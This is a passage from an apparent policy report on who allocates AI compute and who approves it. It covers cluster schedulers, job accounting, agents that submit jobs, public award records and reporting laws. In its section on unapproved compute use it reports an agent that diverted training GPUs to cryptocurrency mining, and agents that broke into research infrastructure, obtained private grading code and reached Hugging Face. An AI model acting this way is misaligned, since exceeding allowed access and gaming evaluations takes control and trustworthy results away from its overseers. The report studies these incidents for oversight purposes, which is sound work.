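| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.42 | A |

One of SchedMD's sample configurations gives fair share a weight of 10,000 and age a weight of 1,000. With equal shares, B leads by about 3,500 points. A's job can't close that gap by waiting, because age adds at most 1,000 points, a maximum it reaches after two weeks. If A's share is 0.75 and B's is 0.25, the lead disappears, and the job that has waited longer runs first if the two are otherwise alike. Whoever sets S can therefore change which job runs next without changing the jobs themselves.

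Administrators can also change the order of the queue with a setting that doesn't name any team. By default, Slurm halves the weight of past use every seven days, so 10,000 GPU-hours count as 5,000 after a week and 2,500 after two. If an administrator chose a half-life of a month, a team that had just finished a large training run would stay at the back of the queue much longer.

Shares matter most when chips are scarce. A team that has used more than its share can still run jobs on idle machines, so its actual use may be far above what it was assigned.

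Slurm stopped using the older formula by default in version 19.05. Slurm's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* describes the current default, which compares S/U instead. In the example, S/U is 0.67 for A and 2 for B when their shares are equal, and 1 for both after the shares change to 0.75 and 0.25. The algorithm makes this comparison at each level of a tree of departments, teams and users. If one department ranks above another, all of its users rank above all of the other's, so a single change near the top can reorder hundreds of people's jobs.

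Teams with equal shares may not get equal computing time if the scheduler doesn't account for past use. Nvidia describes two teams with identical priority and entitlements in one of its schedulers. One ran job after job while the other's job could wait indefinitely, because the software calculated fairness only at the moment it made each decision. To fix this, Nvidia added a record of past use, which affects only capacity beyond each team's guaranteed quota.

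### Time budgets at the Allen Institute

In October 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, published *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, which describes what goes wrong without such shares and explains why Ai2 replaced its scheduler. About 150 researchers use Ai2's thousands of Nvidia GPUs, and at any moment they want two to three times as many as it has.

The old scheduler ran high-priority jobs first, but researchers set the priority themselves and there was no penalty for choosing HIGH. Eventually every job that ran was marked HIGH. Researchers could also protect jobs from preemption, up to a limit for each team. Some started idle jobs to hold GPUs for later debugging. When a machine needed repair, engineers had to negotiate with the owner of any protected job on it. The institute formally decided who got its chips, but in practice researchers made much of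 that decision themselves.

Ai2 first tried stricter rules on priorities, then gave important projects their own GPUs, which sat idle whenever those projects had nothing ready to run. The new system allocates GPU time instead. Leaders decide in advance what share each research effort should get, based on its likely impact, and managers divide those shares further. If a programme gets 70% of a cluster's GPU time and gives one project half of that, the project is entitled to 35%. On 1,000 GPUs, that is 252,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month, and nobody has to approve the individual jobs that use them.

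At Ai2, a job that draws on its team's GPU-hour budget is guaranteed a minimum running time, after which the scheduler may interrupt it to run another job. Ai2 calls this a time-slicing contract. Jobs outside the budget have no guaranteed minimum. Holding GPUs for later now uses up a team's budget, since an idle job on eight GPUs takes 192 GPU-hours a day.

A Korean summary of Ai2's post, 박정환's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), gives results from a 30-day trial:

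| Measure | Before | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Share of available GPU time assigned to jobs | 98% | 98% |
| Promised GPU time that teams received | not reported | 98% overall, at least 90% for each of 15 allocations |
| Wait that nine in ten debugging jobs stayed within | 2 hours | 30 seconds |
| Machine repairs that needed a person to step in | — | 74% fewer |

These are Ai2's own figures from a single month, and they compare one period with another, so other factors could have contributed to the difference. Interactive sessions are now protected for at most eight hours, which is less convenient for researchers. Large jobs sometimes wait longer because the free GPUs are scattered in small groups, a problem Ai2 is still investigating.

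The change altered whose judgement determined the order of jobs. The GPUs were just as busy afterwards as before, so measuring how busy they were would not have revealed it. The percentages managers set now predict almost exactly how much time each team gets, while researchers choose what to do with that time. The institute's managers probably have more control than before over how the GPUs are divided, even though they approve few or no individual jobs.

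### AI that writes the scheduling rule

AI can write a scheduler's rules, make its decisions while it runs, or submit jobs to it. These give AI different kinds of influence.

The best-known AI-written scheduling rule came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes many versions of a program, tests them automatically and keeps improving the best. Google used it on a problem in Borg. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are free, and those processors are then useless for most new jobs. AlphaEvolve's rule scores each machine that could take a job, and the highest score wins. If c is the fraction of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory, the score is:

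score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 8 processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 16 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 32 processors but only 32 gigabytes free, so c is 0.25, m is 1 and the score is −5.5. Under the rule, the job goes to the first machine, because on the second it would use all the free memory and leave 24 processors without memory to run other jobs.

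Before installing AlphaEvolve's rule for placing jobs on machines, Google tested it on simulations of past workloads. The rule helps choose a machine for each job but does not determine whether the job should run. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network trained by trial and error would have scored the machines itself. It preferred AlphaEvolve's rule partly because engineers can read and debug the few lines of code and predict what they will do. After people installed the rule, the AI system had no further part in placing jobs, and people could remove the rule.

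Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, later used a similar open-source tool to write rules for scheduling work across cloud regions, among other tasks. Some of the AI-written rules beat the best published human designs. The tests used simulations and benchmark workloads, so they don't show that companies have let AI govern their clusters.

### AI that places jobs while the cluster runs

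Learned models already help place jobs in production, usually by supplying predictions to a scheduler that people designed. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model used in Google's Borg system. It predicts how long each virtual machine, a rented slice of a physical computer, will keep running, and updates the prediction as time passes. The scheduler can then group virtual machines that are likely to end at about the same time, which leaves more physical machines empty for large jobs. In Google's production trials, the share of empty machines rose by about 2 to 9 percentage points.

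Interruptible GPU jobs pose a similar prediction problem. *GFS* (2025) notes that a provider that interrupts such a job before its guaranteed time is up can't charge for it, and the customer may lose unsaved work. The proposed scheduler forecasts demand to avoid offering capacity that the provider will soon need back. A customer could therefore lose hours of work because of a wrong forecast, although no person or AI system had judged that work unimportant.

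Other designs go further and let a model choose where jobs run. Zhou's master's thesis, *A Semantic-Aware Reinforcement Learning Scheduler for Parameterized Deep Learning Jobs* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to match jobs to different GPUs. It presents a research design, so it is not evidence of how companies run their clusters. Administrators also have reason to hesitate over such systems, because it is hard to explain to a researcher why a neural network scheduled someone else's job first.

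### AI that submits the jobs

An agent that submits jobs can have more influence than a model that assigns them to chips, because the agent helps decide what the chips compute. *Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets one AI agent run jobs on several supercomputers. The agent can choose the next experiment, change its settings and interpret the results. It can shut down while a long job runs, and the system wakes it when the job ends or something goes wrong.

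A test of job placement on four American supercomputers used 83 jobs in 19 rounds. In each round, copies of the same job went to several places at nearly the same time, and the test measured how much later a given choice finished than the fastest copy. Always using the supercomputer Delta added a median of 42 seconds, while the system's own choice added 4.

A fixed formula, not an AI model, made that choice. It estimated the waiting, running and preparation time for every permitted option and chose the smallest total. Joining the shortest queue also had a median extra delay of 4 seconds. Some of the system's choices turned out much worse, so its average extra delay was 536 seconds, compared with 1,141 for always using Delta. The jobs did no real work and only slept for three or five minutes. The experiment provides useful evidence about job placement but little about how well AI agents allocate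 compute.

To size a job, the AI mainly drafted a range of resources, such as one to four GPUs for a small training run. The scheduler picked four, and the run took 345 seconds, including its wait. One GPU would have finished in 58 seconds because its queue was shorter. When Xie and colleagues requested more memory per chip than any machine had, the fixed rules rejected the request on every machine.

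These rules also require the user to have permission and enough credit, and they limit how often the system may retry a failed job. Each supercomputing center keeps authority over admission, priority, fair shares and accounting, so its rules determine whether and when a job can run. Within those limits, two commercial coding agents each prepared and submitted a real job, including the code it ran, and resumed work on it. One job ran for 37 minutes and the other for 84, and neither agent had to check whether its job had finished.

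### Who started a job and who approved it

A job log should make it possible to tell these cases apart. In Slurm's accounting records, a few fields matter most for finding who initiated a job and who approved it.

| Field | What it records | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| User | the login that submitted the job | the initiator, if only one person or agent uses that login |
| Account | the project that the job charges | whose budget paid for it |
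| Service class | the job's special limits or privileges | whether it could jump the queue |
| Submit, Eligible, Start, End | times in the job's life | how long the rules held it back |
| Allocated resources | the processors, GPUs and memory it received | how large it was |
| State | whether it finished, failed, was preempted or was cancelled | how it ended and, after a cancellation, which user stopped it |

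None of these fields records who approved a job. The closest evidence is a separate list, in Slurm's database, of changes to accounts and limits, with the login of whoever made each change. An auditor could use it to find who raised a team's share and so approved its standing budget. Individual jobs are usually approved elsewhere, such as in a chat or a ticket system. Staff could put the ticket number in the job's comment field, but Slurm doesn't require it.

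A shared service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person, makes both roles harder to identify. Suppose a team's experiment tool submits every job under the login "research-jobs". On Monday a researcher uses it to start a 512-GPU run, and on Tuesday an AI agent starts another. The Slurm records list the same user and project for both runs, even if a manager had to approve Monday's and nobody reviewed Tuesday's. The tool may keep its own history of who started each run, but an auditor can match it to the Slurm records only if each entry includes the Slurm job number.

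Personal logins can mislead in the opposite direction. If an agent works under a researcher's login, the log lists the researcher as the initiator of jobs that the researcher may never have seen. Diamond Agent works through connections that a user has authorised, so a supercomputing center's records may well list the user. Diamond Agent's own records also show whether a person or an AI drafted the resource request, which options were ruled out and whether the credit check passed, but they can't show whether the user read the agent's code before it ran.

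An auditor could account for most of a cluster's computing without tracing every job. *Borg: the next generation* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) analysed a month of records from eight Google clusters in 2019 and found that the largest 1% of jobs used more than 99% of the resources. Those clusters mostly ran ordinary computing, so use may be less concentrated in AI clusters. An agent could also split one large study into thousands of jobs, each too small to attract attention. Google's records could help an auditor link such jobs, because they identify some jobs as the children of others. Google scrambled the user names in the published records, so outsiders can group one user's jobs but can't learn who or what that user was.

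## What is observed when AI agents start workloads and people approve them

A job log may list a researcher as the initiator of an experiment that an AI agent designed and launched. To learn how often this happens, outsiders depend mostly on figures that AI companies publish about their own staff. Many of these figures come from telemetry (usage data that software collects automatically), which is good evidence of how long agents run but much weaker evidence of whose idea an experiment was.

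### How much work OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI published its latest figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

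An earlier edition, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how the company measured success up to July. An AI classifier searched researchers' sessions with agents for evidence of how each task had turned out, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The results therefore cover only tasks whose outcomes could be checked, which may be easier than open-ended research. Researchers also choose what to delegate. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed during the year, so part of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at.

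The amount of work grew even faster than the success rate. The median researcher's daily AI use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the list prices an outside customer would pay. Two doublings in about two months fit the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June the median user in the company's research department was already producing 56 times as much output with AI as in November 2025.

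Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, or about 46 hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that a similar figure from August measured running time, not research done, and included subagents, or agents started by other agents. Subagents are a small example of AI-initiated compute use. When a researcher starts one agent and it starts three more, nobody separately approves the chips those three need. Running several agents is also becoming common outside OpenAI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once at some point each week.

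The $2,400 covers running the agents' own models but not the training jobs and experiments that the agents submit, which can be much larger. At $5.30 per GPU-hour, the price in Anthropic's June agreement with SpaceX, the imaginary 5,120-chip-hour experiment at Abilene would cost about $27,000, or eleven times the median researcher's daily agent use. An agent could submit it with a few lines of text that cost almost nothing to produce, so the spending figure doesn't measure how much compute agents direct. According to OpenAI's September report, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute supply had also grown, and the count doesn't separate experiments proposed by agents from those proposed by people.

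### Who chose the experiments

The success rates also don't show who chose each experiment. A person requested each delegated task, but the request may have been as narrow as "run this test again with a smaller model" or as broad as "find out why the model got worse at arithmetic", which leaves the agent to decide which experiments to run.

OpenAI's September report uses Epoch AI's scheme to sort what agents write into six kinds of research work. The first is deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of agents' output, and stated that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

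The share of an agent's output devoted to planning is a poor measure of its influence, though. An agent might write 100,000 words of code in a week and a 200-word note recommending one of two large training runs. The note would be only 0.2% of its output, but it could determine what thousands of chips do for the next month.

OpenAI also interviewed its researchers. When discussing the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of its leading models, they credited people, but they said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, can occupy an enormous number of chips. The researchers also complained about agents' judgement. Their answers suggest that agents now contribute some of the ideas OpenAI spends its compute on, while people still choose among those ideas.

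In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. This is closer to initiating work than OpenAI's success rate is, because a broad prompt leaves more choices to the agent. But the measure weights tasks by how long people would take to do them, so a quick decision to start a huge run counts for very little. Claude also supplied some of the ratings. The 26% is not a share of chips, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the allocation of compute as a separate measurement.

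In one case Anthropic describes, Claude found and repaired the fault in a broken software pipeline, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. In Fama and Jensen's terms, Claude initiated and largely implemented the change, and the engineer ratified it.

There may soon be a better case for letting agents choose experiments. Anthropic compared the next step that its models proposed in research sessions with the step a person had chosen. Its best model proposed the better step in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news's summary of the company's June report, *When AI builds itself*. A manager who believed those numbers would have less reason to check each proposal, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

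Outside evaluators have looked mainly at how fast AI development is moving. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even the full evidence might not show who decides which experiments to run, because a laboratory could speed up by the same amount whether people or agents chose its experiments.

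Logs can't show where researchers' ideas came from. Researchers could report this themselves, but people often misjudge how AI affects their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but people may still misjudge their effects. When Anthropic based part of a risk report on a staff survey, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing could have affected the answers. Researchers would find it at least as hard to say what share of their experiments an agent proposed, since an idea often takes shape over a long exchange between researcher and agent.

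### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examines approval in Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, Claude Code asks permission before it edits files or runs most commands, but users can approve everything in advance, much as a standing budget approves spending in advance. New users gave this blanket approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the tool around 750 times gave it in over 40%.

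Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions of experience. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next, and may include dozens of actions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

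Automatic approval does not necessarily mean an absence of supervision. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, and someone who clicks "yes" hundreds of times in that week may pay less attention than someone who reads the output and stops the agent twice. Fewer interventions can also mean that there was less to correct. Anthropic reports that interventions among its own staff fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while success on their most challenging tasks doubled.

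Still, the data don't show that experienced users interrupt at the right moments. Some of the increase in interruptions is almost automatic, because a beginner who rejects a request at the permission prompt doesn't need to interrupt later. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 100 of 1,000 turns, and the user interrupts 90 turns. The user may have caught 90 of the mistakes or none of them. To find out, somebody would have to examine the uninterrupted turns.

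Stepping in later also wastes more with chips than with text files. If a researcher cancels the 512-chip job at Abilene after two hours, it has already used 1,024 chip-hours. A run on 10,000 chips would use 20,000 in the same time. Checking the request before the start would have taken one person a few minutes. Late intervention is reasonable for small jobs, where reading every request would use more resources than the occasional wasted run, but the case for it weakens as jobs get larger.

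On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Asking for clarification helps when the agent is unsure, but gives no protection when it is confident and wrong. OpenAI's September report found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. This shows that people steered longer tasks, but not how often they refused what an agent proposed.

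### Whether reviewers catch bad proposals

Anthropic disclosed in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the approval rate alone doesn't show how closely users reviewed the requests. A better test is to give reviewers proposals known to be bad and count how many they approve.

People are more likely to miss a bad item when bad items are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewing a request for chips is a different task, but a manager who sees one harmful proposal among hundreds of sound ones has the same reason to stop expecting one.

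People can check an AI system's work less carefully when the system is better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications with help from an AI system. Recruiters with the more accurate system put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the less accurate one, whose mistakes apparently kept them alert. If the same holds for research managers, they could review agents' proposals less carefully as the proposals improve, and the remaining bad proposals would be more likely to pass.

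Code review is closer to what happens in an AI laboratory. OpenAI researchers reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that an AI model trained to criticize code found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and raised fewer false alarms. Reviewers therefore do better with AI help, but they then depend partly on another AI system to find errors.

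Reviewers are also short of time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. An organisation in that position can slow down, hire reviewers, review less carefully or give some of the reviewing to AI. Anthropic has given some to AI in Claude Code, which has an option for a second AI system to screen the agent's actions. In Anthropic's tests, the screening missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A tired person might miss more, but with this option people no longer approve each action. Their control comes from choosing the screening system and its rules.

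None of this research tested requests for compute. A scheduler already checks the easy parts of such a request, such as the number of chips, the time limit and the remaining budget. A reviewer's judgement matters most for whether the experiment is worth running and whether the code does what the agent says it does, which take longest to assess.

### Agents that use compute without permission

An approved job may do something nobody approved. The clearest published case involves ROME, an agent model from a team linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The team reported in *Let It Flow* (2025) that during training, the agent had diverted some of its assigned GPUs to cryptocurrency mining. Nobody had instructed it to, and its tasks didn't require it.

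Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious network traffic from the team's training servers before the researchers noticed a problem. They initially treated it as an ordinary security issue and traced it to the agent only after comparing the times of the alerts with their training records. A job log alone would have been little help, because it would have listed a legitimate training job with a human initiator and an approved budget.

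In this case, the cloud provider noticed mining traffic that the user had missed. It could do so without knowing what the training was for, because mining leaves recognisable traces on a network. If an agent instead used spare chips for an unapproved experiment that resembled its assigned work, the firewall probably would not flag it.

In OpenAI's case, the agents went beyond the machines they had permission to use. On July 19, 2026, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change the settings of an evaluation and obtain its private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI's September report mentions that the compromise of its research infrastructure was discovered, but doesn't say whether a person or a monitoring program discovered it. The agents may have used few chips, but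 access to settings can matter more than chip-hours because settings affect what other people's jobs do.

These incidents show that agents can use compute in ways their operators never approved, and the ROME case shows one way to detect this. They don't show how common it is. If a company finds five cases in a month, the known rate is one in 200,000 if its agents launched a million jobs that month, but one in 2,000 if they launched 10,000. If its monitoring catches only a tenth of cases, the true rate is ten times higher in either example. A company that publishes its incidents without the number of ordinary jobs or any test of its monitoring may look worse than a competitor that found no incidents because it did little monitoring.

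### Stopping work that has already started

OpenAI stopped or restricted large parts of its own research several times in 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or restricted | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | a service that ran software for training | agents had compromised research infrastructure |
| August 7 | work on the Astra model outside high-security research environments | early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
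| Announced August 18 | reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| September 20 to October 1 | training and evaluation of the most capable models | a research model had gained limited internet access |

OpenAI's September report doesn't mention the owners of its rented hardware in its account of the first three of these decisions. OpenAI, as the tenant, had the power to stop particular workloads. These decisions are also much stronger evidence of human control than a high approval rate, because people stopped work that the company badly wanted to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the risks behind the August decision, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also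 moved resources towards safety.

But each pause was short and came only after agents had done something alarming or a model had shown signs of a dangerous ability. A company that pauses for longer risks falling behind its competitors. This may be why Anthropic, according to The Next Web, used its June report to call for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development.

Most of the GPUs freed by the August 7 restriction went to other work. In the following week, the number allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that, for every 100 GPUs allocated beforehand, Astra-class models went from about 25 to 10 and other models from about 75 to 88, so the total barely changed. Researchers told OpenAI that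 they had found other uses for the compute.

People could and did refuse particular workloads, but refusing one didn't determine what would run instead. Researchers and teams with other work waiting, and perhaps their agents, made that choice.

OpenAI has since made stopping faster. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Monitoring can also stop a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The automatic stop matters because the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. On the 512 chips at Abilene, 35 seconds is about five chip-hours, but a job whose problem went unnoticed for six hours would use 3,072 chip-hours. A delay in detecting a problem could therefore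 matter far more than a delay in stopping the job. An agent can also do some kinds of damage in less than 35 seconds.

During the September pause, OpenAI also argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under this proposal, published on September 28 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a run would stop unless people had made the case for continuing it, so stopping it would no longer depend on somebody noticing a problem. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal it was still working towards. The proposal covers only the largest and most advanced reinforcement learning runs, so an agent could still start a 512-chip experiment on a small model without anyone's approval.

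## What public records already say about large workloads

Governments own some of the world's most powerful computers, and they publish who asked for computing time, who received it and what it was for. AI companies mostly keep this information private. The US Department of Energy's supercomputers include Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Its INCITE programme awards up to 60% of the time on these two machines, according to OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026), a notice from Oak Ridge's computing center.

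### One application, from proposal to published award

To apply, the researcher who leads the project, called the principal investigator, writes a proposal that explains the problem, methods and milestones, and requests a number of node-hours. A node is one machine in the cluster, usually with several GPUs, and a node-hour is the use of one node for an hour. Potential scientific or business impact counts most, according to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*.

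Outside experts in each discipline then judge the proposal's merit, while staff at the two computing centers check whether the team's software is ready for such large machines. An awards committee makes the final decision. INCITE (2024) listed the committee's members as the directors of the two centers, their directors of science, the programme's manager and senior management.

In Fama and Jensen's terms, the investigator initiates the project and the committee ratifies it. Much of the monitoring comes later. According to *INCITE Program*, a page from Argonne's computing center (ALCF), awards last one to three years, and a team that wants to continue must show what it achieved with the hours it used.

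INCITE (2025) announced 75 awards for 2026 from 143 proposals, an acceptance rate of 52%. The programme also publishes a short sheet on each project listing its title, lead investigator, machines and node-hours.

### How concentrated the awards are

The sheets INCITE (2026) published for 2026 add up to 69.4 million node-hours, a little under half of what applicants requested. The ten largest projects account for 20.7 million of them, or 29.8%. Node-hours on different machines aren't equivalent, so it is safer to look at each machine separately. The table includes Polaris, a smaller computer at Argonne.

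| Machine | Projects | Node-hours awarded | Share held by the ten largest awards | Their share if all awards were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 51 | 37.6 million | 29% | 20% |
| Aurora | 36 | 29.3 million | 52% | 28% |
| Polaris | 15 | 2.4 million | 87% | 67% |

These are this report's own calculations from the project sheets. Some projects use more than one machine, so the project counts add up to more than 75.

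The largest award went to AuroraGPT, a project to build AI models for science. It received 3 million node-hours on Aurora. Each node has six GPUs, so the award equals 18 million GPU-hours. That is more than the 14.4 million chip-hours in the earlier example of a training run on 10,000 chips, though the chips differ.

Rick Stevens of Argonne leads AuroraGPT. Researchers from Argonne and Oak Ridge, the laboratories that house the computers, lead 12 of the 75 projects and hold 19% of the node-hours. Their share isn't evidence of favouritism, because people who work beside a supercomputer probably know better than most how to use it, and outside experts review their proposals too. But anyone who suspects favouritism can start from a list of names and hours, which nobody outside Google can do for its TPUs.

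JPMorgan Chase, which helped finance the buildings at Abilene, also appears on the list as a user, with 240,000 node-hours of public computing time to study an algorithm for quantum computers.

The record has some gaps and inconsistencies. The announcement names Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals as the recipient of 1.3 million node-hours for research on drugs that target RNA, while the project's sheet names Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University as lead investigator. The published set has no sheet for an announced award of 210,000 node-hours on Polaris to William Collins of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. More importantly, the announcement gives only the number of proposals, so the public can't see what the 68 unsuccessful ones would have done. Dahl's method, which counts vetoes as well as successes, would need that information.

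### Jobs inside an award

An INCITE award gives a research plan a budget of node-hours to draw on. The public list of awards would be the same whether a million node-hours were used for a few enormous simulations or thousands of small ones.

Software already helps make some of these choices. Noa Marom of Carnegie Mellon University leads a project with a million node-hours on Aurora to find useful organic semiconductors. Machine-learning models help select which materials to simulate, and the team uses the results to train better models for the next selection. Another project, led by David Trebotich of Lawrence Berkeley, has a million node-hours on Frontier to simulate heat and water moving through underground rock, and uses AI to adjust part of the simulation.

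The public record names Marom and Trebotich as the initiators of these projects, which is accurate for the awards as a whole. But a particular simulation may have been initiated partly by a model that the team trained. These models have much narrower tasks than the AI agent at Abilene, and both teams describe them in their project summaries. However, the names and hours on the list would be the same if a team gave a general-purpose agent its login and let it choose every simulation.

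### Public programmes that don't own the chips

In other public programmes, the government may decide who gets computing time on machines it doesn't own. Garrido-Merchán groups the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) with Europe's EuroHPC as initiatives that pool publicly funded capacity for broad access. But companies also contributed to the NAIRR pilot that the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024. Microsoft, for example, promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. Researchers who receive these credits run jobs on Microsoft's chips, but the public programme chooses which projects get them.

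The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission subsidises access to GPUs that private cloud companies own. It selected the start-up Sarvam to build an Indian language model and granted it 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. This comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, roughly as many as AuroraGPT received on Aurora. Counting chips by owner would put these H100s under a private cloud company, although the government decided who would get them and for what purpose.

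EuroHPC, by contrast, owns or part-owns the European supercomputers whose time it awards. Under the rules it introduced in 2025 for companies developing AI, a newcomer can get up to 5,000 GPU-hours within days, and a more experienced team can get up to 50,000 through a fast track. Larger requests need a fuller review. The agent's experiment at Abilene, at 5,120 chip-hours, would be slightly over the newcomer limit.

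The British government's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. In January 2025 the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* recommended appointing programme directors with significant autonomy to allocate this kind of capacity to projects of national importance. These directors could act faster than a panel, but fewer people would have a say.

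Public ownership doesn't by itself give users control over the rules either. Garrido-Merchán adopts the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principle that most people affected by the rules of a shared resource should be able to take part in changing them. INCITE's published list makes its award decisions easier to examine, but the leaders of the computing centers still make those decisions, with many scientists involved as reviewers.

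### What laws ask private companies to report

Private companies don't have to publish anything like INCITE's list. Some laws require them to report very large amounts of computing to a government, but each law covers only part of the chain from the computers' owner to the jobs they run.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, asked for reports on both hardware and its use. A company had to report the location and total capacity of any cluster that it acquired, developed or possessed if the cluster could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. In the unit this report uses, that is:

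10²⁰ / (2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 H100e

The capacity at Abilene is about 20 times that. The order separately required companies to report on training, or plans to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and on how they protected it. It set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

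Together, these reports could have linked a cluster to a user and a training run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed system for regular reporting.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose AI model must notify the European Commission within two weeks if the model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, or if the company learns that it will. The Act's preamble justifies this early notice on the grounds that large training runs take planning, including setting aside compute in advance. Someone in the company must therefore have decided to allocate the compute before the notice is due, but the company doesn't have to tell the Commission who. These duties may also not cover a model that the company uses only for its own internal processes.

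California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with internal use. Its strictest rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't have to publish them.

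This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring disclosure about approval. A company could comply by describing a sensible review process, without reporting who approved a particular workload or whether anyone had ever refused one. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

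| Law | What the company must report or publish | What the information is about |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | the location and capacity of a large cluster | an owner or other holder of chips |
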